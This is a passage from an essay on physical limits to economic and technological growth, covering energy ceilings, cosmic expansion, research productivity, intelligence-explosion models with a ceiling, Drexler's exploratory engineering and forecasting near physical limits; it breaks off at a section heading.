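*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) calls the total starlight available in a region its *luminosity limit*. The useful work done by a civilisation that runs on starlight can approach this limit but never reach it, because some energy is always lost in conversion.

They suggest that a civilisation might exceed the limit by taking energy from a star's matter. Gas that falls onto a neutron star or black hole releases far more energy than it would by fusion. They also discuss the speculative idea that some known pairs of stars, in which a dense star draws gas from its companion, are living things or machines feeding in this way, though nobody has evidence of this.

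The most energy anyone could get from a star's matter is *mc²*. For the Sun, this is 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, about 1,500 times what it would radiate in 10 billion years at its present brightness. Yet if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would use up the Sun's entire mass in about 2,500 years.

Growth may stop long before that. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* compares the luminosity limit with ten scenarios for the Earth in 1,000 years, in which energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's level to about 17,000 times that level. All ten fall below the limit, and Balbi and Lingam note that energy use has stopped growing in five of them. Researchers built the scenarios by combining political, economic and technological assumptions and discarding inconsistent combinations, so the scenarios are evidence that a future with little growth is coherent, but not that it is likely.

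### Why expansion into space cannot restore exponential growth

Other stars would supply more energy and matter, but not at an exponential rate. Suppose a civilisation spreads outwards in all directions at a constant speed *v*. After *t* years it occupies a volume of (4/3)π(*vt*)³. The annual increase divided by the volume is 3/*t*, so the territory grows by about 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. The speed cancels out of this ratio, so a civilisation with faster ships would have more stars at any given time but the same percentage growth in territory.

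Individual colonies could still grow exponentially for a while. A new colony that began with as much power as we use today and doubled it every year would capture the whole output of a Sun-like star in 44 years. It would then have to stop growing, while other colonies were just starting at the frontier. Once most of the territory has filled up, the economy as a whole can grow only as fast as the frontier adds new stars.

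To keep growing by a fixed percentage *r* each year, the civilisation would have to expand its frontier faster and faster. A sphere of radius *R* grows in volume by *r* each year only if its surface moves outwards at *rR*/3, which reaches the speed of light, *c*, when *R* = 3*c*/*r*. At 2.3% growth, that radius is about 130 light years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's method, the civilisation would need all the starlight within that distance, equal to about 37,000 Suns, roughly 1,800 years from now. After that, even a frontier moving at the speed of light would expand too slowly to sustain the growth rate.

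The 3/*t* rule also overestimates growth, because it assumes that stars are evenly spread in every direction. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc only about a thousand light years thick. Once the expanding sphere has passed through the top and bottom of the disc, it reaches new stars only by spreading outward along the disc, and the growth rate falls to about 2/*t*.

### The limit from cosmic expansion

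The expansion of the universe would eventually stop even this slow growth. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated that a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules if the density of dark energy stays constant and the expansion keeps accelerating. Galaxies more than about 14 billion light years away recede too fast for anything we send to reach them. A machine that has to send energy back can go only half that far, and expanding space stretches the wavelength of the returning radiation, which reduces its energy.

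In a universe like this, even empty space has a temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Cooling a computer below that would use more energy than it saved. Dividing the available energy by Landauer's minimum at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most the civilisation could ever process. Computing near each energy source and sending home only the results would avoid the losses from stretched light, but the total would be about a sixth as large because the distant computers would soon be out of reach.

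Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, which they take as a doubling of computing power every 18 months, cannot continue for more than 600 years. That is about 399 doublings, the number needed to go from a single bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰. But computing is already well past a single bit. If the world's computers process 10³⁰ bits a year, which is a guess, only about 300 doublings are left, and they would take 450 years.

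Neither number is a forecast of when computers will stop improving. Most of the energy would take billions of years to arrive, and the universe would take even longer to cool to its final temperature. Exponential growth would end long before then because the frontier would expand too slowly to sustain it. Reversible computers could also do more computation with the same energy.

### Hanson's limits to growth

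Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that the economy cannot keep growing at familiar rates for even ten thousand years. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes the numbers:

1. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand years contain 667 such periods, which multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰.
2. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, and the region within a million light years about 10⁷⁰.
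3. If people could use every one of those atoms, each would have to support 10¹³⁰ times the whole of today's economy.

A doubling every 15 years is about 4.7% a year, which is fast by recent standards, but slower growth makes little difference. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes 2% annual growth and finds that after 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. That is more than one of today's world economies for each atom in the galaxy, and nobody could reach most of those atoms in that time.

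Hanson repeats the argument in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. He writes that if the economic growth rates of the last century continued for a million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰. That is much too small, because it corresponds to growth of only 0.7% a year, or one doubling per century. The world economy grew by about 3% a year over the last century, which would give a factor of about 10¹²⁸⁰⁰. Correcting the mistake strengthens his argument, because even 10³⁰⁰⁰ is far more growth than matter could support if each atom can produce only a limited amount of value.

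Critics dispute that condition. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that people could live in virtual worlds, where everyone might rule a private utopia, and saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue there forever. He did not expect a shortage of computing power to matter, because hardly anyone would care whether a simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

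This is partly right. A song or a program can reach a billion people with little more material than it took to reach a million, and Hein and Rudelle's exponent of 1.48 means that GDP has been growing faster than energy use. But virtual worlds and any virtual people would have to run on computers, which use energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the Sun's whole output could power about 2 × 10²⁵ equally efficient minds, or 2 × 10¹⁵ times the present population. At 2% annual growth, the economy would be large enough to give each of them a thousand times today's average income in about 2,100 years. Making minds a million times more efficient would add another 700 years.

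After that, the economy could grow only if each life became more valuable without using more energy. Hanson replied that people may well enjoy virtual experiences, but are unlikely to value them enormously more than ordinary life. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but he thinks creatures similar to humans would gain much less from the extra detail.

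An online discussion of *This Can't Go On* quotes a 2009 argument by the philosopher Toby Ord for a limit on how valuable a region of space can be. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, and if a region's value depends only on its state, one of those states must be at least as valuable as all the others, and no other arrangement of the region could improve on it.

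The maximum could still be extremely high. Elsewhere in the discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter suggests that consciousness may have economies of scale, so that a mind a million times larger might be worth more than a million ordinary ones. In principle, value could rise much faster than matter. If the value of a memory were proportional to its number of possible states, which is 2ⁿ for *n* bits, adding one bit every 35 years would produce 2% annual growth. But nobody would pay twice as much for a memory with one extra bit. Caplan's objection holds only if value can grow exponentially with resources, or without them, and the number of possible states gives no reason to expect either.

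Measured GDP might keep rising anyway, because statisticians compare each year's goods with those of the year before and multiply the changes together. A long series of small improvements could therefore compound to a factor of 10²⁰⁰ without anyone feeling 10²⁰⁰ times better off. For this reason, Hanson's argument is not a proof about GDP. It is still a strong argument about physical output, and the plateau view of technology relies only on the argument about physical output.

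### Scarcity, slow growth and a final total

"Running out" can mean the end of cheap supplies, of fast growth or of all growth, and these could be separated by very long periods. Cheap supplies would end first. At 2.3% growth, people would use up the best sites for renewable energy on Earth within about 80 years. Energy would then become more expensive unless engineers had found a cheap alternative, such as fusion or solar power from space, which would end the scarcity and allow fast growth to continue.

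Fast growth ends when no new source is large enough or close enough to continue it. This happens when energy use is somewhere between the heat limit on Earth and the full output of the Sun. If civilisation spreads to other stars at close to the speed of light, fast growth could last up to about 1,800 years from now. If energy use doubled every year, fast growth could end within 50 years. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the size of the supply.

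The total matter and energy available to a civilisation can keep rising enormously after its growth rate has slowed. Between its hundredth and its thousandth year of expansion, a civilisation spreading at constant speed would multiply its territory a thousandfold, although its annual growth rate would fall from 3% to 0.3%. The total would stop rising only when cosmic expansion had put every remaining galaxy out of reach, many billions of years from now. For almost all of that time, the civilisation would grow very slowly by our standards but have far more matter and energy than anyone has today.

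## Running out of easy discoveries

People tend to make the easiest discoveries first. In 1998 Robin Hanson used this point against Vinge's idea that smart machines would build smarter ones at an ever faster pace. Some people, Hanson wrote, imagine an engineer who redesigns its own mind to be 1% smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to make the next 1% improvement a little sooner. If each step is as hard as the last, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But if the engineer starts with the easiest improvements, each step is harder than the last, and the extra intelligence may only offset the added difficulty.

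Hanson gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, but each extra year of schooling eventually adds less to their productivity, because schools teach the most valuable concepts first. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain practice. If the time to make a product falls by 20% whenever a factory's cumulative output doubles, a factory that has made 1,000 units must make another 1,000 to cut the time by 20%, and then 2,000 more to cut it by 20% again. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up, because chips became harder to design.

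These cases show that growing difficulty can cancel out growing ability, but not that it always will. Of these cases, chip design most resembles a singularity, because better chips help engineers design the next ones.

### A model of research effort

Let *A* be the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *S* the research effort, such as the number of researchers. In suitable units, a simple model of progress is:

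growth rate of *A* = *S*/*A*^β

The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, growth slows unless research effort increases. When β = 3, doubling the level of technology, *A*, makes *A*^β eight times as large, so keeping the growth rate constant takes eight times as much effort. After ten doublings, technology is about 1,000 times better and the effort needed is about a billion times greater.

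With constant effort and β = 3, *A*³ rises by the same amount each year. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year, it takes 117 years to double and another 933 years to double again. Permanently increasing the number of researchers tenfold would make *A*³ rise ten times as fast, but in the long run *A* would be only about 2.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Hanson similarly argued that a single increase in researchers' intelligence gives the economy a one-time jump, which hardly implies faster growth afterwards.

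### What economists have measured

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared growth with research effort for chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research. They then divided the growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

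The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by about 35% a year, between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, used the same method and found the same pattern among firms in Germany and China.

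The two American results imply very different values of β. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 15% more researchers than the last, and β is about 0.2. American technology as a whole improves by roughly 1.8% a year, so it takes about 39 years to double. Research effort doubles three times in that period, so β is about 3. By this measure, ideas have become harder to find much more slowly in chips, the most famous example of the trend, than in technology in general.

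As described earlier, the energy efficiency of AI chips could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude without reversible computing. If β stayed at 0.2, only about 22 times as many researchers could keep improvement at a constant pace across that range. This extrapolation is optimistic because it applies a figure for transistor counts to energy efficiency and assumes that whatever replaces silicon gets harder to improve no faster than silicon did.

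The result for chips depends on what counts as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, note that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life gained, not in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why anyone should treat exponential growth as normal when chips are already millions of times denser than they were. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Whether exponential growth is getting harder is the relevant question for a plateau, because the distance to a physical limit is a ratio, and a fixed number of extra transistors covers less and less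 of it.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, although research can take decades to affect productivity and old knowledge can lose its value. A fixed delay cannot by itself produce a steady decline in measured research productivity. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 years and research takes 26 years to have its effect, each year's growth comes from a quarter as many researchers as are working that year. Measured research productivity is then a quarter of its true value every year, and the trend does not change. Lost knowledge could matter more. If pests overcome a crop's resistance, for instance, breeders must do new research just to keep yields where they were.

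*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge. It examined American firms over four decades and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth stayed positive and fairly steady, but firms' average growth after allowing for their patents declined. On this evidence, researchers are as productive as ever and something else is holding back growth.

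Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since both trivial improvements and major inventions can earn one. But if patents had become mostly trivial, their relationship with productivity should have weakened. The finding is therefore a serious objection to using slow economic growth as proof that discoveries are running out. It does not affect the figure for chips, which is based on the performance of the chips themselves.

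The dispute matters for forecasts about AI. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, large numbers of AI researchers are what the economy needs. If the constraint lies elsewhere, they could produce many inventions without much economic growth.

### When machines do the research

Research effort has so far depended mainly on people, and it cannot keep growing forever if the population stops growing. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because education levels and the share of effort going to research were rising. Growth could slow markedly once these stop rising. But he also considers the possibility that AI will augment or replace human researchers.

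If machines do the research, better technology can increase research effort as well as make discoveries harder. Suppose effort rises in proportion to *A*^*k*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies effort by 2^*k* and difficulty by 2^β, so each doubling takes less time than the last if *k* is greater than β and more time if *k* is smaller.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) repeats a well-known argument in which *k* = 1 and β = 0. Computers double in speed after two years of research. If AI systems running on those computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If discoveries got harder at the rate measured for chips (β = 0.2), this would be delayed only to about 4.7 years. With β = 3, each doubling would take four times as long as the last, so the first three would take two, eight and 32 years.

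AI software probably lies between these cases. Davidson and Houlden's *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, equals 1/β in this model. Their estimate of 1.2 implies a β of about 0.8, just low enough for progress to accelerate when *k* = 1.

Machines can also add to research effort by increasing in number. If factories doubled the number of AI researchers every year, effort would double every year too, even without better designs. With β = 3, effort must double three times for technology to double once, so technology would eventually double every three years instead of every 39. Better technology could also speed up the factories, and growth would then accelerate even though discoveries were getting harder as quickly as in the American economy.

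In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding doubts that automating research would have such a dramatic effect. He quotes Ramez Naam's observation that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones, yet its growth has slowed. He adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Naam's example is good evidence about partial automation, where better computers speed up only some of the work and people do the rest, but weaker evidence about full automation.

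Vinding's point about hardware still holds under full automation, because experiments and chip production still take time. More computing power also doesn't always mean more research effort. Alexander Chislenko warned in 1998 that if engineers can imitate the mind of a small insect, computers a million times faster will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Better research would require better designs for minds as well as faster machines.

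### The same model with a ceiling

None of these versions of the model contains a physical limit, so technology can grow without end. Let *A*max be the highest level that physics allows, and multiply the growth rate by (1 − *A*/*A*max):

growth rate of *A* = (*S*/*A*^β) × (1 − *A*/*A*max)

The new factor is close to 1 when technology is far below the ceiling and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The table uses β = 3 and *k* = 4, so each doubling of technology makes discoveries eight times harder but multiplies research effort by 16. Technology starts at 1, initially growing at 2% a year, and the ceiling is 1,000.

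| Technology level, *A* | Research effort, compared with the start | Year reached | Growth rate at that moment, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 16 | 25.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 45.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 million | 49.7 | 180% |
| 500 | 63 billion | 50.2 | 500% |
| 900 | 660 billion | 50.4 | 180% |
| 990 | 960 billion | 50.5 | 20% |
| 999 | 1 trillion | 50.6 | 2% |

In this model, technology takes 25 years to double for the first time, but later rises from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about eight months. The growth rate peaks halfway to the ceiling and falls back to 2% at 99.9% of it, even though research effort is by then a trillion times its starting level. Without the ceiling, technology would become infinite in year 50. Gregory Benford wrote in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. He was thinking of breakdowns and power failures, but a ceiling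 has the same mathematical effect.

Raising the ceiling hardly changes the timing. If it were a million instead of 1,000, technology would still be halfway to the ceiling shortly after year 50. But in the model, effort grows as fast as technology allows, which would take enormous amounts of hardware and energy. If limited energy kept effort constant from *A* = 500 onward, growth at *A* = 999 would be only 0.13% a year instead of 2%.

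Hutter applies the two kinds of limit to computers. An explosion that turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers stops when the matter has become the best possible computer, while one that turns more and more matter into computers stops when it has used all the matter within reach.

The ceiling is also hard to detect in advance. At *A* = 10, it reduces the growth rate by only 1%, too little to notice in real data. A forecaster who looked only at the first 45 years could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000, a million or nonexistent, and would have to estimate it from physics.

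### Harder to find or finite in number

Discoveries can keep getting harder to find without ever running out. Prime numbers, for example, become rarer as numbers get larger. About one number in five is prime near 100, but only about one in 230 is among 100-digit numbers. Yet Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Stable chemical elements, by contrast, are finite in number. Chemists discovered the last one, rhenium, in 1925, and further searching won't find another unless the list is wrong.

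In the research model, β describes the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and *A*max describes their finite supply. Bloom and colleagues measured the difficulty. Their results would be the same whether chips were a million times below their physical limit or had no limit, so falling research productivity is not evidence that technology is close to a limit.

Growing difficulty can still produce what looks like a plateau. With β = 3 and *k* = 1, technology that starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year would take nearly 10 million years to get halfway to a ceiling of 1,000. After about 2,500 years it would have reached 10 and be growing at only 0.02% a year. People living then might think they had reached the limits of physics, even though the ceiling was 100 times higher than their level of technology.

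Vinding uses both slowing innovation and physical limits to argue against a growth explosion. He cites Bloom and colleagues for the first and the efficiency of motors and pumps for the second. He also notes that growth in the performance of the world's top supercomputers began to slow between 2010 and 2013. The motors are evidence of a ceiling because engineers know the maximum efficiency and can measure how close they are to it. The supercomputer slowdown isn't evidence of one, since tighter budgets or slower progress in silicon would produce the same curve. A slowdown caused by cost can also reverse if spending rises. Vinding wrote that the rapid growth of AI training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018, but the largest runs have grown enormously since then, mainly because companies spent far more on them.

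### Combining old ideas

Every discovery also provides material for later ones. Guzey and colleagues suggest that ideas may be getting harder to find within each narrow field but easier to find overall, because inventors can draw on everything others have invented. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar point with a growth model in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), in which new ideas come from combining pairs of old ones.

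The number of possible pairs of *n* ideas is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so it roughly quadruples when *n* doubles. Suppose there are 100 ideas and 1% of pairs produce a useful new one. The first round of combinations tests 4,950 pairs and gives about 50 new ideas. Each later round tests only untried pairs. There are about 20,000 ideas after six rounds and about two million after the seventh.

By then there are about two trillion possible pairs. A researcher testing one pair every working day, or about 250 a year, would need almost eight billion years to test them all. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of potential ideas. In his model, growth eventually depends on the share of output a society spends on that work. A singularity would greatly increase this capacity, but the number of untested combinations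 would still grow faster than machines could test them.

This is a good answer to the worry that inventors will run out of things to try. Whether it also prevents a plateau in performance depends on whether performance has a maximum. Suppose half of all combinations score above 1 point, a quarter above 2, an eighth above 3 and so on without limit. Doubling the number of combinations tested then raises the best score by about one point. Since *n* ingredients can form 2ⁿ combinations, each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations and, if all of them can be tested, adds about a point to the best score. Recombination would then keep performance rising steadily even though high scores were exponentially rare.

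If physics sets a maximum of 100 points, however, no mixture can score higher, no matter how many remain untested. Having more combinations to try makes it more likely that somebody finds a design near the maximum, so recombination should make performance plateau sooner. It can raise the plateau only by producing a different way to do the job that the old limit does not cover. For example, combining a compressor with a refrigerant makes a heat pump, which delivers more heat per unit of electricity than the best possible electric heater but has its own thermodynamic limit.

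Variety has no comparable limit within any period that matters to people, so recombination supports the endless novelty that Deutsch and Crawford expect. But that novelty would be in what people make, not in how efficiently a motor can run or how fast a signal can travel.

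## Why technology near its limits could be easier to forecast

A physical limit helps forecasters long before technology gets near it, because it rules out everything beyond it. This was the central point of Michael Nielsen's 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. He argued that people can learn a lot about what a superintelligence could not do without knowing anything about the machines it would build.

### Ruling outcomes out

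One of Nielsen's examples is signalling faster than light. Under special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about the order of two events if light could not have travelled from one to the other in time. A faster-than-light signal would connect two such events, so for some observers it would arrive before anyone sent it. If one of those observers relayed an answer by the same method, the answer could arrive before the question left. Nobody has seen anything like this, and Nielsen concluded that such signals are very probably impossible for any designer.

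He also discussed machines that copy unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine can copy a quantum bit that is definitely 0 and one that is definitely 1. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the input is an equal combination of 0 and 1, the output must be an equal combination of "both bits 0" and "both bits 1". Measurements of the two bits would then always agree. But measurements of two independent copies would disagree half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the input. Physicists had known everything this argument uses since the 1920s, yet two groups noticed the consequence only in 1982. Today's list of impossible things is therefore probably incomplete even if today's physics is right, and people can add to it by reasoning alone.

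Nielsen took another example from computer science, the problem Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of a logic circuit from a short description of it. A few pages can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) gates. Ordinary computers that make no random choices provably cannot solve this problem efficiently. Nielsen wrote that this is also proven for quantum computers, but it is widely believed rather than proven.

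Vinge once suggested that any goal humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity. He later accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

A physical limit helps a forecast more when technology is already close to it. The light-speed limit barely constrains a forecast of spacecraft speeds, which could still rise 1,600-fold, but it almost completely determines the delay on a message to Mars. Radio already travels at light speed, so if people are still sending such messages in the year 3000, each will take between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, as it does now.

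### Showing that something is possible

Ruling things out puts an upper limit on performance. To find lower limits, the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for introducing the idea of molecular nanotechnology, uses a method called *exploratory engineering*. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that a design made this way leads to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

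Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes the design rules from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). The designer rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. The aim is to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". *Theoretical Applied Science* adds that designs should be simple and have generous safety margins. It excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and dramatic breakthroughs in weather forecasting, because they would take new science as well as new engineering.

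Drexler's usual example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is the rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

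A rocket that changes its speed by *Δv*, with exhaust leaving at speed *u*, ends with a fraction e^(−*Δv/u*) of its starting mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, only 4.4% of the starting mass remains, and the other 95.6% is propellant (fuel and oxygen). Suppose tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant. They would make up 9.6% of the starting mass, more than the 4.4% that remains, so a single-stage rocket could not reach orbit. With two stages, each providing half the speed, 13% of each stage's starting mass is left for whatever it carries, so the payload is 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7% of the rocket's starting mass.

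An engineer could thus have known decades in advance that such a rocket's payload would be between 1.7% of its launch mass, which a crude design achieves, and 4.4%, which would require weightless tanks. SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose exhaust is somewhat faster, can put about 4% of its launch mass into orbit. Combining upper and lower limits can therefore give a narrow forecast for a machine that no one can build yet.

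Physical limits don't show when technology will reach them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, but the first satellite didn't fly until 1957. Hanson, who greatly admires *Nanosystems*, makes this objection in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Drexler is right about what physics allows, but that the same conclusions would fit technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or ten times more slowly for millennia. He guessed that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had covered 10 to 30% of the distance to full nanotechnology. At a steady pace, the rest would take another 63 to 243 years.

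Drexler applied the method to solar sails before he applied it to nanotechnology. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) discusses his sail designs. In 2019, a successor to the Planetary Society's LightSail test craft used sunlight to raise its orbit. Its sail was a plastic film far thicker than the metal films Drexler had proposed, so the flight confirmed that solar sailing works but did not confirm the performance he expected.

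### The dispute with Smalley

Drexler's best-known proposal is a factory whose tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in position and join them. According to Open Philanthropy, he envisaged placing molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and performing more than a million operations per second. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought this was physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their four letters arguing about it.

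Smalley originally objected that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines, like enzymes, would have no fingers, because atoms inside a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories would bring molecules together with conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away.

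In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

Phoenix, who worked for an organisation that promoted research on molecular manufacturing, thinks critics should either identify a specific error or say they don't know. This is fair if a design is complete enough to check, but nobody can find an error in a part that its designer hasn't specified. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones says he found no obvious violation of physical law in *Nanosystems*, but complains that many vital components were "black boxes". He also thought Drexler's supporters underestimated how much trouble strong surface forces and the constant jostling of molecules would cause.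 The physicist Philip Moriarty added in the comments that, 15 years after researchers had first arranged single atoms into a pattern, no one had demonstrated any of the book's reaction steps in a laboratory.

Rockets passed this test much better than nanofactories, because their engineers could estimate the weight of every major part from similar parts. The whole nanofactory design depended on reactions that were uncertain, so its calculated performance was a lower bound only if those reactions work. No one has built such a factory. Drexler has since written that the greatest challenges are institutional and informational, not technical or scientific, but Jones's evidence suggests otherwise.

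In Edge's *Drexler's Law*, Drexler also forecasts that technology will evolve toward the limits set by physical law, and that getting close to them requires building with atomic precision. The precision requirement is plausible for computer memory and the strongest materials, where a single misplaced atom can matter. It is too broad as a general rule, since a good electric motor gets within 4% of perfect efficiency with ordinary copper and steel.

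### Predicting what advanced agents would do

Physics may also help to predict behaviour. In 1998 Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of light speed. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and nearly all of both lie outside the solar system. A wave moving at between 50% and nearly 100% of light speed would reach a star 1,000 light years away in 1,000 to 2,000 years. The fastest spacecraft so far would take about 1.5 million years.

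The weak premise is that the superintelligence would want to expand into space. Vinding suggests that an advanced civilisation might put off aggressive expansion because it would spoil a chance to learn how other civilisations develop, or because distant colonies would be hard to control. There is also no sign that such a wave of expansion has come from anywhere else, as noted in the discussion of the silent sky.

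In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that if light speed limits travel, the colonists at the frontier will be descendants of those who moved on quickest, because the others are behind them. The forecast therefore depends less on what most colonists want. Even if 99 colonies in 100 never send out settlers, the remaining one supplies all the new settlers, and their descendants may inherit whatever made it expand. This selection requires colonists to vary and to be free to leave, so a single authority that controlled every launch could prevent it.

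Bostrom's other forecast has the same weakness. He expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if many independent agents were competing. For example, if energy cost 10 units at one star and 15 at the next, and moving it cost 2, traders would move energy until the price gap shrank to 2. A forecaster could predict this without understanding the traders' minds. But Bostrom suspected there might not be multiple competing agents after a singularity, and without them he would have to forecast from one agent's values.

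### Similar problems, similar designs

Different designers who face the same problem under the same physical laws may arrive at similar solutions. Vinding cites eyes and large brains, which evolved several times independently, as evidence that advanced civilisations would do so. People in different parts of the world also developed farming, cities and writing separately.

These cases support convergence on a general plan more than on details. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with lenses, but the eyes are wired differently, as described earlier. Writing systems all record language but differ even more. No one who had seen only Egyptian hieroglyphs could have worked out Chinese characters.

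Designs close to the optimum don't have to be identical either, so near most smooth optima, performance is much easier to predict than design. Consider the vehicle described earlier, whose owner pays for energy and for the traveller's time. If *v* is the speed divided by the best speed, the total cost is proportional to *v*² + 2/*v*, which is 3 at *v* = 1 and about 3.03 at *v* = 1.1. Travelling 10% too fast raises the cost by only about 1%, so two builders who both come within 1% of the lowest possible cost could choose speeds that differ by nearly 20%.

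Convergence is still useful evidence when the designs arose independently. Similar airliners from rival manufacturers are weaker evidence than similar eyes in animals that evolved them separately, because manufacturers can look at each other's planes.

### An argument about saturation

In *Re: The Singularity*, an exchange on the Extropians mailing list in July 1998, Hanson asked Eugene Leitl whether a forecast of 2098 made then would be no better than one made in 1898. Leitl essentially said yes, if a singularity came before 2098. He said a forecaster could safely rule out only what physical law forbids, which wasn't much. As the one exception, he allowed that Hanson's predictions might be accurate if technology ran into "saturation".

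Hanson replied that a forecast improves whenever it gives the right answer a higher probability, even if it rules nothing out. He listed quantities such as the number of descendants his 1898 ancestor would have in 2098, their mass and their lifespans. Even if his own guesses about these were more spread out than his ancestor's, he said, he would be more likely to have put some probability on the truth.

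Suppose the ancestor had given a 99% chance to between 1 and 10,000 descendants, spread evenly over those four orders of magnitude, and 1% to the next 16 orders. Hanson spreads his probability evenly over all 20. If the answer is about a trillion, Hanson gave the right order of magnitude only a 5% chance, but that is 80 times the ancestor's 0.06%. If the answer is 500, the ancestor did better, with 25%, so a broader forecast is an improvement only if the number is as uncertain as the forecaster thinks.

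Clemmensen, who mostly sided with Leitl, conceded that people understood physics better than in 1898 and could therefore rule out more. Leitl granted Hanson's logic but called the distinction "not practical", because the forecaster would gain so little from it. He doubted that words like "age" and "distance" would still apply for most of Hanson's quantities. He used "saturation" to mean that progress starts to fall below what had been a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A few days later Leitl wrote of a "shrinking window of predictability" and thought it dangerous to assume that anyone could usefully forecast decades of dramatic growth. Hanson answered that forecasting always gets harder the further ahead one looks, and asked why a singularity should add a special difficulty. Leitl's reason was that the range of possible developments would suddenly explode, but he never explained why.

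Leitl's exception deserves more weight than it received. Saturation would make forecasts from 1998 accurate only if the forecasters had expected it. If they had instead extended a straight trend line for a century, their error would be larger the earlier the trend leveled off.

### A forecast with a ceiling

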